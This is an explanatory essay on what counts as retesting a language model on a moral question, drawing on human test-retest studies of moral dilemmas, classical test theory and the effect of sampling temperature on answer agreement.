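# What counts as retesting a language model on a moral question

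## Reliability in people and how a language model produces an answer

In a retest, a researcher asks the same respondent the same question again to see whether the answer stays the same. Psychologists use retests to find out how far they can trust a single answer from a person. Researchers now want to know how far they can trust a single answer to a moral question from a large language model, the kind of program behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is less clear what counts as retesting a model.

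Suppose a woman reads on a Monday that a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and that a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. She is asked whether turning it is morally acceptable, and she answers yes. The following Monday she reads the same words and answers no. She was clearly asked the same question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, followed this procedure with a series of dilemmas in which someone must sacrifice one person to save others. The same participants judged the same acts three times, 6–8 days apart.

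Suppose somebody types the trolley question into a chat program and the answer is yes. They could ask again in the same conversation, in a new one, or some months later, when the company may be using a different model under the same product name. Each choice changes something different, and none is obviously equivalent to asking a person again on the second Monday.

### Reliability and correctness

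Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as the extent to which test scores are consistent across occasions of testing, editions of the test, or raters who score the responses. A measurement can be reliable but inaccurate. *Reliability*, the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The distinction is useful for moral questions, which often have no agreed answer key, because a researcher can find out whether a respondent answers yes both times without deciding whether yes is right.

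High reliability alone therefore doesn't show that a score is accurate. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) points out that a bias absorbed from training text pushes answers in one constant direction, so a model can repeat itself perfectly and still give a misleading score. Low reliability is a bigger problem, because the correlation between a measure and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. In Lin's example, the highest observable correlation between a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 and a perfectly measured outcome is √0.40, or about 0.63.

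In classical test theory, the oldest body of theory on reliability, an observed score is X = T + E, where T is the respondent's true score and E is error. The true score is the average the respondent would obtain over many replications of the measurement, not a hidden fact that a better instrument would reveal, so it depends on what counts as a replication. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, hold that no definition is universally right and that the choice depends on what the investigator wants to conclude. If replications of the trolley question always use the same words, any effect peculiar to those words is part of T, but if they include other phrasings, that effect is part of E. Lee and Harris describe an investigator who wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order with other questions on another day, but computes a coefficient from one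 sitting. That coefficient leaves out differences between days, so it probably overstates the reliability the investigator asked about.

### Where the variation comes from

In *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, Schmidt and Hunter (1999) argue that measurement error comes from ordinary psychological processes that one can name and study. One of these, random response error, is moment-to-moment variation in a respondent's answers when the wording and the occasion stay the same. For example, the woman might skip the word "side", or a worry might distract her. Such slips average out over the items of a long questionnaire, but they can't average out in a single dilemma.

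Transient error comes from the respondent's state on a given day, such as mood or fatigue. It affects all her answers that day and has gone, or changed, by the next. Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003), in *Beyond alpha*, found it in measures of cognitive ability, personality and affective traits (lasting tendencies to feel good or bad). It was especially large for the affective traits. The study did not cover moral judgment.

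Wording-specific error is variation caused by a question's phrasing rather than its content. It is one case of what Schmidt and Hunter call specific error, a respondent's idiosyncratic reaction to some feature of the test. Perhaps the woman takes "morally acceptable" to mean "not a crime". She will read it the same way next Monday, with the same effect on her answer, so a retest in the same words cannot expose such an error. Schmidt and Hunter stress that specific errors tend to cancel across different questions but recur from one occasion to the next for any one question.

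Scorer error is disagreement between the people or programs that turn a response into a score. It hardly arises when the respondent ticks a box, but it matters when someone else must decide whether a written answer amounts to a yes. This is common with language models, because human annotators or another model must classify their free-text answers. Agreement between scorers doesn't show that the other errors are small. Schmidt and Hunter illustrate this with a projective test, in which people tell stories about pictures. The scores of two judges reading the same stories may correlate at 0.70, while those of different judges scoring parallel versions from different days might correlate at 0.30 or less.

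The woman's answer may also differ because of true change, meaning that her view itself has changed. During the week she might read an argument about using people as means, find it convincing, and come to think that turning the trolley is wrong. Her second answer would then report her view as accurately as her first did, so the difference should not be counted as error. Lee and Harris list an unchanged true score among the assumptions of any direct retest, along with the absence of memory, fatigue and practice effects. These effects are forms of carryover, which is any influence of the first test on the answer to the second. Someone who remembers saying yes may say yes again to be consistent, and the retest then makes her look steadier than she is.

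Whether a change counts as transient error or true change depends partly on theory. Le, Schmidt and Putka (2007), in *The Multifaceted Nature of Measurement Artifacts*, count day-to-day variation as error only if the attribute is supposed to be stable over that period. A measure of mood should therefore capture daily variation, but a measure of commitment to an employer should not, since few theorists would define commitment so that a worker with a cold is less committed than the same worker in good health. Anyone who retests a moral judgment assumes, usually without saying so, that a moral view is more like commitment than mood.

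If a person answers yes and later answers no, those two answers alone cannot show which process caused the change. Knowing the time between the tests helps a little. Over a few minutes, random error can change the answer and memory of the first answer can strongly influence the second, but the person's mood and opinion are unlikely to change. Over a week, mood and opinion may change, and memory of the first answer may fade.

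### What each design holds fixed

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between the answers the same people give to the same questions on two occasions, usually reported as a correlation across respondents. Only the occasion changes. Parallel forms are two differently worded versions of a test built to measure the same thing. Giving both forms to the same people on the same day varies only the wording, while giving them some days apart also varies the occasion.

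Internal consistency is the degree to which a person's answers to several questions on the same topic agree. The person and occasion stay the same while the questions vary, so one sitting is enough. A respondent who endorses both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" is inconsistent, and Lin reports that language models sometimes do this. Agreement between raters is measured by having different people or programs score the same response.

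Only errors that a design allows to vary can lower its coefficient, so these designs are not interchangeable. The table below applies Schmidt and Hunter's analysis and assumes one objective scoring rule in every row except the last.

| Design | Random response error | Transient error | Wording-specific error | Scorer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest, same wording on different days | lowers it | lowers it | no effect | no effect |
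| Parallel forms on the same day | lowers it | no effect | lowers it | no effect |
| Parallel forms on different days | lowers it | lowers it | lowers it | no effect |
| Internal consistency, one sitting | lowers it | no effect | lowers it | no effect |
| Agreement between raters of one set of responses | no effect | no effect | no effect | lowers it |

Schmidt and Hunter regard giving parallel forms of a test on different days as the ideal, since only that design is sensitive to all three kinds of respondent error. It also takes the most work, and most researchers report internal consistency instead. Schmidt, Le and Ilies conclude that this practice leads researchers to overestimate reliability.

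### How a model produces an answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for computing with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same during ordinary use.

The model works on text that software has cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each step it takes in all the text currently in front of it, the context, up to a maximum length called the context window. From the weights and the context it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

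p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here p(i) is the probability that token i comes next, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how spread out the random choice among possible next tokens is. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the computation for the next token.

Suppose that "Yes" and "No" are the only likely first words of the answer, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.94, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.67. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Some systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which is called nucleus or top-p sampling.

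A model may write several paragraphs on a moral question before it reaches a verdict, and each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. An answer that happens to open with the number of lives at stake has a different probability of ending in yes than one that opens with the rights of the worker on the side track, so a small chance difference early on can determine the verdict. Still, if the weights, context and settings are fixed, there is some overall probability that the answer will end in yes, and each answer is a single random draw with that probability.

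### What persists from one question to the next

A plain model keeps nothing between calls. In a call, software sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model returns a continuation. The call does not change the model's weights, and neither the prompt nor the continuation affects later calls unless the software sends it again. A chat seems continuous because the chat program resends the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier answers, with each new message.

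A session is one such conversation, including the text that accumulates as it continues. A fresh session is a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones. Carryover is possible when a question is repeated within a session, because the model's input then includes its first answer, but not between plain calls that share no text.

Most commercial products place a system prompt before the conversation. This is a set of instructions from the company or developer that the user normally does not see. It may prescribe a tone or role and include the day's date. Many products also have a memory feature, which stores notes on earlier conversations, or passages from them, outside the weights and copies some of them into the context of later conversations. When memory is on, a conversation that looks new may not be a fresh session in the sense used here.

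The weights can also change, though not through use. A snapshot is one fixed set of weights, and the company can put a new snapshot behind the same product name without the user noticing. Lin warns that GPT-4 in March of one year may respond to the same prompts substantially differently from GPT-4 the following September, so evidence of reliability applies only to the version tested.

### Putting a number on agreement

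The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, called the flip rate in some papers. It is the probability that two answers obtained under stated conditions differ. If a model answers 100 dilemmas twice and 14 of the answers change, the estimated disagreement rate is 0.14. The rate depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are, because someone who says yes to nearly everything will agree with herself most of the time even if she doesn't read the questions.

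Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p(o) as the observed share of agreement and p(e) as the share that chance alone would produce,

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)).

In the example, p(o) is 0.86. If the model says yes to 90 of the 100 dilemmas in each round, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. If it says yes to 50 in each round, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.72. The disagreement rate is 0.14 in both cases.

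The usual measure of reliability in people is the correlation between two sets of answers, which shows whether respondents keep their relative positions. If five people rate an act 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale and a week later rate it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1.00, even though all five changed their rating. Lee and Harris note that reliability coefficients also depend on the group tested. When everyone holds nearly the same view, even small errors change the order of respondents and make the correlation low.

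A researcher testing one model has only one respondent and so cannot compute a correlation across respondents. Drawing more answers from the model does not add respondents, and Lin lists treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants among common statistical errors. The researcher can instead correlate the two rounds across dilemmas, but this measures whether the model orders the dilemmas the same way twice, while the human coefficient measures whether respondents keep their order relative to one another. A correlation across several models is closer in form to the human one, but its size depends on which models are included.

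### Five ways to ask again

The literature does not agree on what a retest of a model is. Stanford AIMS Lab calls the run-to-run variation at temperatures above zero the closest analogue of classical test-retest error. Lin defines test-retest reliability for models as stability when the same prompt goes to the same version, with the same settings, across sessions or time intervals. Neither definition covers everything that a user might mean by asking again. There are five candidate procedures:

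1. Resampling sends the identical prompt to the identical model again and draws a new answer.
2. A fresh session on another day puts the same question, after an interval, in a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones.
3. Asking again with the first answer remembered repeats the question while that answer is in the context, either because the conversation has continued or because a memory feature has supplied it.
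4. Rewording puts the same question in different words, as a parallel form does.
5. Asking a newer version puts the same question to a later snapshot, often one that carries the same product name.

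## What a repeated moral question measures in people

Many people change their answers to a moral dilemma over a week. In the three-round study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, about half the ratings differed between the first two rounds. The researchers recruited 461 people through Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants, and admitted only native English speakers living in the US or the UK. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 288 people remained for the first two rounds and 241 for all three. About 95% were British.

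Participants rated whether the person in each of six dilemmas should sacrifice one life to save several, on a seven-point scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds so participants would be less likely to recognise the stories. The table gives the results for the first two rounds.

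| Act | Test-retest correlation | Changed the rating at all | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luring a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Directing poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Killing a patient whose organs would save five | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Killing a fellow hostage so that the others go free | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
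| Smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The 14% who crossed the midpoint went from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.56 points. A further 5% moved from a verdict to "Neither", so about 19% no longer held the judgment they had given a week earlier. Another 6% moved from "Neither" to a verdict. The remaining 24% only changed how strongly they approved or disapproved.

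The correlation and the share of reversals rank the dilemmas differently. The organ case had the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation, probably because most participants firmly rejected killing the patient, so their answers differed too little to produce a high correlation.

Reversals were spread widely. Of the participants, 46% reversed no judgment, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed three or more. If everyone had the same independent 14% chance of reversing each judgment, the shares would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. These are close enough to the observed shares that a small group of careless or fickle participants cannot explain the result.

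### Explanations without support

Sacrificial dilemmas may be a special case because philosophers designed them to be hard. Rehren (2020) tested this in a master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, using the 241 people who completed all three rounds. He compared the dilemmas with general statements from two questionnaires, such as "It's acceptable to steal food if you are starving". The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven kinds of cooperation, including family and property. The ranges below span these topics.

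| Material | People | Interval | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas, rounds 1 and 2 | 241 | 6–8 days | 0.67 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas, rounds 2 and 3 | 241 | 6–8 days | 0.74 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation | 137 | 30 days | 0.66–0.87 |
| Moral Foundations | 137 | 30 days | 0.46–0.75 |
| Moral Foundations | 123 | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, rounds 1 and 2 | 127 | about 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 |
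| Moral Foundations, rounds 2 and 3 | 127 | about 1 year | 0.73–0.83 |

Rehren had expected the dilemmas to be less stable than the statements, but they fell in the middle of the range. The comparison is loose, because the samples and rating scales differ. The single dilemmas were about as stable even though the 30-day and 37-day figures come from ratings averaged over several statements, which reduces random error.

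People might also have grown surer of their views. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that ratings would then have moved towards the ends of the scale. But of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, 45% were towards the nearer end, which is not clearly different from half.

The least worrying explanation for philosophers is that participants thought about or discussed the dilemmas and changed their minds for a reason. In the third round, 16% of participants reported having done so. They accounted for 17% of the rating changes between the first two rounds and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking did not predict who would change, apart from two very weak effects on reversals, in opposite directions.

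Participants who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again in the third, with an odds ratio of 4.94. If an argument had persuaded them, they should have kept the new view. The researchers take this as evidence against the explanation from reasons, though not as a refutation. People often misjudge why they changed their minds, and one of the scales had poor internal consistency. The study did not test situational influences, such as tiredness, alcohol or the way a question is framed.

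### Ten sessions instead of three

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked each question far more often in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Their participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In a typical pair from the larger of two experiments, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited 5 years, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited 3 years. The descriptions also gave the patients' weight and how many hours they could work after the transplant.

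Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first experiment and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' left-right positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to notice. They analysed data only from people who gave at least half of the 600 requested answers, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first experiment and 52 of 82 in the second.

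A person's stability on a repeated pair was the share of occasions on which they made their more frequent choice. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 was 80% stable. In the second experiment, average stability was above 98% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

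This instability of 12–14% is the share of occasions on which a person gives their less frequent answer, so it isn't directly comparable to the 14% of judgments that people reversed in the trolley-style dilemmas, which measures how often two answers differ. If a person chooses patient A on a share p of occasions, the probability that two of their answers differ is 2p(1 − p). For someone who is 86% stable, this is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.24. The average is lower because many participants were perfectly stable. The published means and standard deviations give an average disagreement rate of roughly 0.2 for the controversial pairs.

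Stability as Boerstler and colleagues define it also cannot fall below 50%. A participant who answered by tossing a coin on ten occasions would average about 62%, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly. A stability of 62% can therefore mean that a person has no preference.

The researchers found that people's choices were least stable when the decision was close. They estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. In the controversial pairs, choices tended to be more stable when this gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since in the example pair above people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds).

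They also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choice in every possible pair. In the second experiment, models from different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. The fitting itself caused some of this disagreement, since even models fitted to the output of a perfectly consistent rule made the same prediction for only 89% of pairs.

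This leads Boerstler and colleagues to warn that developers who want an AI system to follow people's moral views often survey those people only once, and so cannot tell a settled preference from a passing one. The researchers accept a single session where 80–90% stability is good enough or where preferences are likely to be clear. For grave decisions, such as who gets a kidney, they want the same people surveyed again at different times. Close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs the features, but they are also where a single answer is least trustworthy. The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake.

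### Several causes behind one number

A reversal rate of 14% is compatible with very different accounts of what goes on in people. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a dilemma allows only yes or no. The following would all produce the same 14%:

- Everyone has a fixed view, but on each occasion has a 7.6% chance of giving the wrong answer by a slip.
- 28% of people have no view and in effect toss a coin, while the rest never waver.
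- 14% of people come to hold a different view during the week, and nobody makes a mistake.

Transient error could also produce the same total, if the 7.6% who answer out of character do so because they are exhausted or angry that day. Memory, by contrast, lowers the rate of changed answers. If a fifth of participants recall their first answer and repeat it, a rate that would have been 17.5% falls to 14%.

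A third round can show whether changes last. If a person says yes with a fixed probability p, independently each round, the probability that their answer changes between the first two rounds is 2p(1 − p), and the probability that it changes both then and in the third round is p(1 − p). So half of those who change in the second round will change back in the third, whatever p is. If the changes were lasting and 14% of people changed each week, only about 14% of those who changed in the second round would change again.

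Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's odds ratio implies that roughly a third of those who reversed once reversed again. This conversion is rough because their statistical model adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, and their scale had a midpoint. Still, a third is between 14% and 50%, which suggests a mixture of passing and lasting changes.

In such data, a bad mood that has gone by the following week looks the same as a slip. To tell transient error from random response error, a researcher needs at least two answers from the same day as well as answers from different days, as in the second kidney experiment. The researcher can then compare disagreement within a session with disagreement between sessions, and the excess between sessions reflects what changed from day to day. The general method of dividing variation among sources in this way is called *generalisability theory*. *Recent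 Proposals to Estimate Transient Error Within the Classical Test Theory Tradition* reviews three simpler procedures and concludes that they cannot match the theory's advantages, though they may be enough for many applications.

### Choosing the interval

With a longer interval between tests, people remember less of the first one, but their views have more time to change. No interval removes both problems, and the best choice depends on how quickly people forget the material and how quickly their views change.

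Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, gave 80 psychology students a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in one sitting of 20–25 minutes, and analysed the answers of 66. Students can easily remember a number and repeat it, so the researchers replaced the numbered scale with a slider, whose exact position is hard to recall. Each student's answers varied even though the students had almost no time to change their views, but this variation was much smaller than the differences between students.

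Some of that variation must come from imprecise use of the slider. The researchers argue that imprecision cannot explain all of it, because a model with separate variation for two groups of questions (harm and fairness in one; loyalty, authority and purity in the other) fitted the answers better than a model with a single source of noise. Average answers also shifted after the first pass through the questionnaire and then settled, so people may respond differently to a question the first time they see it than when they see it again, even within minutes.

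In data Rehren analysed, 127 people rated the Moral Foundations statements twice, about two and a half years apart. Depending on the topic, 13–20% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, compared with 14% for dilemmas judged a week apart. If moral views drifted steadily, the longer interval should have produced far more reversals. Most of the disagreement probably appears within a few days, with little true change afterwards. Rehren is more cautious because the people and the questions differed, and the same 127 people might have been steadier over a week.

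The 127 people were more consistent over the following year than over the first two and a half years. The shorter interval might explain this, but the dilemma ratings also became more consistent, even though both of their intervals lasted a week. Their correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.74 for the same 241 people, perhaps because those people had become familiar with the questions or remembered their earlier answers. The effects of unequal intervals and repeated exposure are hard to separate when every respondent goes through the rounds in the same order.

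### Separating reliability from change

A correlation between two rounds depends on how precisely each round measures people's views and how much people's order on those views changes between rounds. The correlation alone cannot separate the two, because a value of 0.66 could reflect a reliability of 0.66 and no change in order, or a reliability of 0.83 and a correlation of 0.80 between people's true scores.

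In *Separating reliability and stability in test-retest correlation* (1969), the sociologist D. R. Heise showed that a third round solves the problem under certain assumptions. Let R be the reliability, meaning the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Let s12 be the correlation between true scores in rounds 1 and 2, and s23 the correlation between true scores in rounds 2 and 3. The observed correlations are then

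r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

R = r12 × r23 / r13

The stabilities are s12 = r13/r23 and s23 = r13/r12, and their product is the stability over the whole period. The function documented in R Documentation's *heise* returns these four values from three rounds of data.

Error weakens the correlation between any two rounds equally, however far apart they are, while true change in people's views builds up from round to round. If the correlation between rounds 1 and 3 (r13) is about as high as those between neighboring rounds (r12 and r23), people's views have hardly changed and error keeps the correlations below 1. If r13 is much lower, changes in their views have accumulated.

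Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do not report r13, so a worked example has to invent it. Take the published averages for the 241 people, r12 = 0.67 and r23 = 0.74, and suppose that r13 had been 0.60. Then

R = 0.67 × 0.74 / 0.60 = 0.83

s12 = 0.60 / 0.74 = 0.81

s23 = 0.60 / 0.67 = 0.90

In this invented case, error would account for 17% of the variance in ratings. Someone who mistook the first test-retest correlation for the reliability would put it at 33%. Even without the third value, the two published values limit what the reliability can be. Neither the reliability nor a stability can exceed 1, so if the method's assumptions hold, r13 must lie between 0.50 and 0.67, and the reliability between 0.74 and 1.

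The formula assumes that reliability is the same in all three rounds, which is doubtful if people answer more carefully or more confidently once they know the questions. It also assumes that errors in one round are unrelated to errors in another, but someone who remembers and repeats a careless first answer repeats its error too. If people remember the previous round better than the one before it, r12 and r23 rise more than r13, and the formula overestimates the question's reliability.

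The third assumption is that views in round 3 depend on views in round 2 and on nothing earlier. People who drift away from a settled position and later return to it violate this assumption. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and found that the overall pattern fitted settled dispositions better than active updating of beliefs. When people drift and return slowly, the formula counts part of a real but temporary change as error, so it underestimates reliability.

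*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations of this assumption can bias the estimates heavily, and that the estimates can vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. In the invented example, with 241 people, chance could easily move r13 from 0.60 to 0.55 or 0.65, and the estimated reliability would then be 0.90 or 0.76.

Researchers have nevertheless used the method widely. In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera applied it to 74 adults who took a knowledge test once before and twice after family planning training, which ought to change their scores. In *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, Hout and Hastings (2012) applied it to 265 General Social Survey questions and found reliabilities above 0.85 for 80 of them and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 84. In an analysis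 cited in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, that survey's reliability averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66–0.68 for the rest. By comparison, moral dilemmas with a reliability of at least 0.74 would not be unusually noisy.

### What a comparison with a model requires

Retests of a model are comparable with these human figures only to the extent that they let the same things vary. In the dilemma study, people read almost the same text each time, gave one answer per round and could not look up their earlier answers. Everything else in their lives could change from week to week. A researcher who tests a model has to decide what, if anything, will vary between rounds in place of those changes. If nothing does, the result is closer to answers from a single sitting, and the weekly figure of 14% is the wrong benchmark.

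A comparison between people and a model has to treat true changes of view the same way for both. The human figure includes an unknown amount of true change, while a fixed snapshot of a model has no later view. The researcher can try to remove true change from the human figure with a third round, or else has to acknowledge that only the human figure includes it. Memory also affects the comparison. People may have a faded, partial memory of their first answer, unlike a model that has no access to its first answer or one that has the full text.

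To compare people with a model, the answer format and the counting rule must also match. The same 288 people changed 49% of their judgments if every change of rating counts, 19% if every abandoned verdict counts, and 14% if only reversals count. A yes-or-no question put to a model has no "Neither" and no degrees, so 14% is the closest of the three figures, though it comes from people who could have chosen the midpoint. The correlation of 0.66 measures how well people kept their rank within a group, so it cannot be compared with one model's disagreement rate.

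## Drawing a second answer to the same prompt

In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed a thought experiment that Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick took up in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), an influential account of classical test theory. A researcher asks Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain so that he forgets the question, and asks him again. Mr. Brown is unsure how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds the researcher calculates the share of yes answers.

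Suppose the share of yes answers is 0.7. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, Mr. Brown's true score is 0.7, the average of his answers. Every yes is 0.3 too high and every no is 0.7 too low. Over the whole series these errors cancel, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7.

Resampling a language model, by sending it the same prompt again, seems to do this in a few seconds, though no researcher can do it to a person.

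### Why test theory needed a brainwashed man

Classical test theory took its idea of error from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a star's position many times gets slightly different readings, but no reading affects the next, so their average is a sensible estimate. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, explain why this reasoning fails for people. The true score is an expected value, so it depends on probabilities. On the usual interpretation, an outcome's probability is the share of trials in which it occurs in an endless series of independent trials, such as coin tosses. But people who face the same question repeatedly learn, tire and get used to the procedure, so their answers are not independent.

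The brainwashing makes Mr. Brown's repeated answers independent of one another. Borsboom and colleagues call the story a functional thought experiment. It gives the mathematics a meaning by letting readers think of a person's answers as if they were throws of a die. It neither refutes nor supports a theory, whereas Galileo imagined a heavy and a light object tied together to refute Aristotle's theory of falling bodies.

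Some test theorists define the true score without imaginary repetitions of the test. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) allows it to be defined by a statistical model, as the expected score of a person with given traits. This definition is only as good as the model.

Forgetting alone would not make the repetitions independent. *Item Response Theory* (2021) singles out memory in its definition of the true score, but Mr. Brown must also be no more tired or practised in round 50 than in round 1. The researcher would have to return him to exactly the state he was in before the question, or make a thousand exact copies of him and ask each one once. Human studies can only roughly approximate this by making repeated questions harder to recognise.

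### The argument for resampling

A language model appears to make the imaginary series real. The argument runs as follows:

1. A respondent's true score is the average answer over repetitions that do not influence one another and that find the respondent in the same state each time.
2. Separate calls to a model share no text, and the software makes a new random choice in each, so no answer influences another.
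3. A call leaves the weights as they were, so every call reaches the same respondent.
4. The share of yes answers over many calls therefore estimates the model's true score on the question.
5. Mr. Brown's answers varied because he was unsure about the United Nations. If a model's answers vary, it must likewise be unsure about the question.

A researcher can check whether the answers are independent and whether the model has stayed the same, and can usually meet both conditions. There is much less support for inferring from varying answers that the model is uncertain.

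### Are the draws independent?

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, asked models to make the same judgment 100 times and called the assumption of independent errors "trivial" in this setting. That is nearly right for the draws themselves. Borsboom and colleagues point out that no trials are perfectly independent, but that it would be hair-splitting to object to assuming independence for dice. A random number generator comes about as close to independence as dice do.

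The software around the model can still make one answer depend on another. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns about response caching, in which a program stores a reply and returns it whenever it receives the same query. OpenAI and Anthropic did not do this when Lin was writing, but a researcher's own tools might. Lin suggests switching the cache off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Switching it off is better because an identifier makes the prompts slightly different. Memory features on chat websites can also make answers depend on each other, which is one reason Lin recommends calling the model directly. Researchers should also use a different seed, the number that starts the random number generator, for each answer, because two answers with the same seed can be a single draw recorded twice.

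These precautions secure what Lord and Novick called experimental independence, in which one person's errors are independent of each other. They don't remove a bias in the weights, which affects every draw in the same way and is therefore part of the true score. With 1,000 draws and a true score of 0.73, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.73 × 0.27/1000), or 0.014. The estimate is very precise, but it applies only to one model's response to one prompt.

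### Is the respondent unchanged?

A fixed snapshot of a model meets this condition better than any person could, because it does not tire or learn from the question, and every call starts from the same weights. The researcher must select an exact version of the model.

But Mr. Brown also has to be in the same state each time, and his state includes his mood. If he is irritable on the afternoon of the experiment, he is irritable for every answer. The perfect experiment would therefore count the effect of his mood as part of his true score for that afternoon, though it might be gone the next day. Resampling a model has the same limitation, because the average includes the effect of everything in the context that stays fixed across calls, such as the instructions in a system prompt.

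### The temperature objection

Mr. Brown has no dial that controls how much his answers vary, but a model has a temperature setting. Take a model that must answer with one word, either "Yes" or "No", and call the difference between the scores of the two words the gap. The general formula for token probabilities then reduces to

p = 1/(1 + exp(−gap/T)),

where p is the probability of the favoured word and T the temperature. Two independent draws disagree with probability

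2p(1 − p).

The table applies both formulas to a gap of 1. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, for a set of dilemmas. The model favours "Yes" in half of them and "No" in the other half, always by a gap of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of the favoured answer | Two draws disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 39% | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 14% | 0.72 |
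| 0.2 | 0.993 | 1.3% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

The weights, the question and the scores are the same in every row. A researcher who samples at a temperature of 1 would report that the model's answers barely agree with each other, and one who samples at 0.2 would report almost perfect reliability. At 0.4, the disagreement rate matches the 14% of dilemma judgments that people reversed after a week. This match isn't evidence that the model is as reliable as people, because setting the temperature to 0.4 times the gap between the scores gives 14% whatever the gap is.

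Other settings have similar effects. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach 0.9. At a temperature of 0.4, "Yes" reaches that threshold alone, so "No" is excluded and the disagreement rate falls from 14% to zero. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of only 0.73, so both words are kept and the rate remains 39%.

Still, the objection doesn't make resampling worthless. At one temperature, two questions can differ in their disagreement rates only because the model's scores differ. A dilemma with a gap of 2 produces less disagreement than one with a gap of 1 at every temperature above zero, so the ranking of one-word questions doesn't depend on the setting. A researcher who knows the temperature can also recover the gap:

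gap = T × ln(p/(1 − p)).

If 924 of 1,000 answers at a temperature of 0.4 are "Yes", the gap is 0.4 × ln(924/76), or about 1. This estimate is unreliable at low temperatures because the less favoured answer almost never appears. With a gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.2, ten draws all agree more than 90% of the time. When they do, they look the same as ten draws from a model with a gap of 5.

One could also argue that a temperature of 1 is the natural setting, because pretraining adjusts the model's weights using the unscaled probabilities. Adopting it would give everyone the same setting to report, but it would not show that the spread of answers measures doubt about a moral question.

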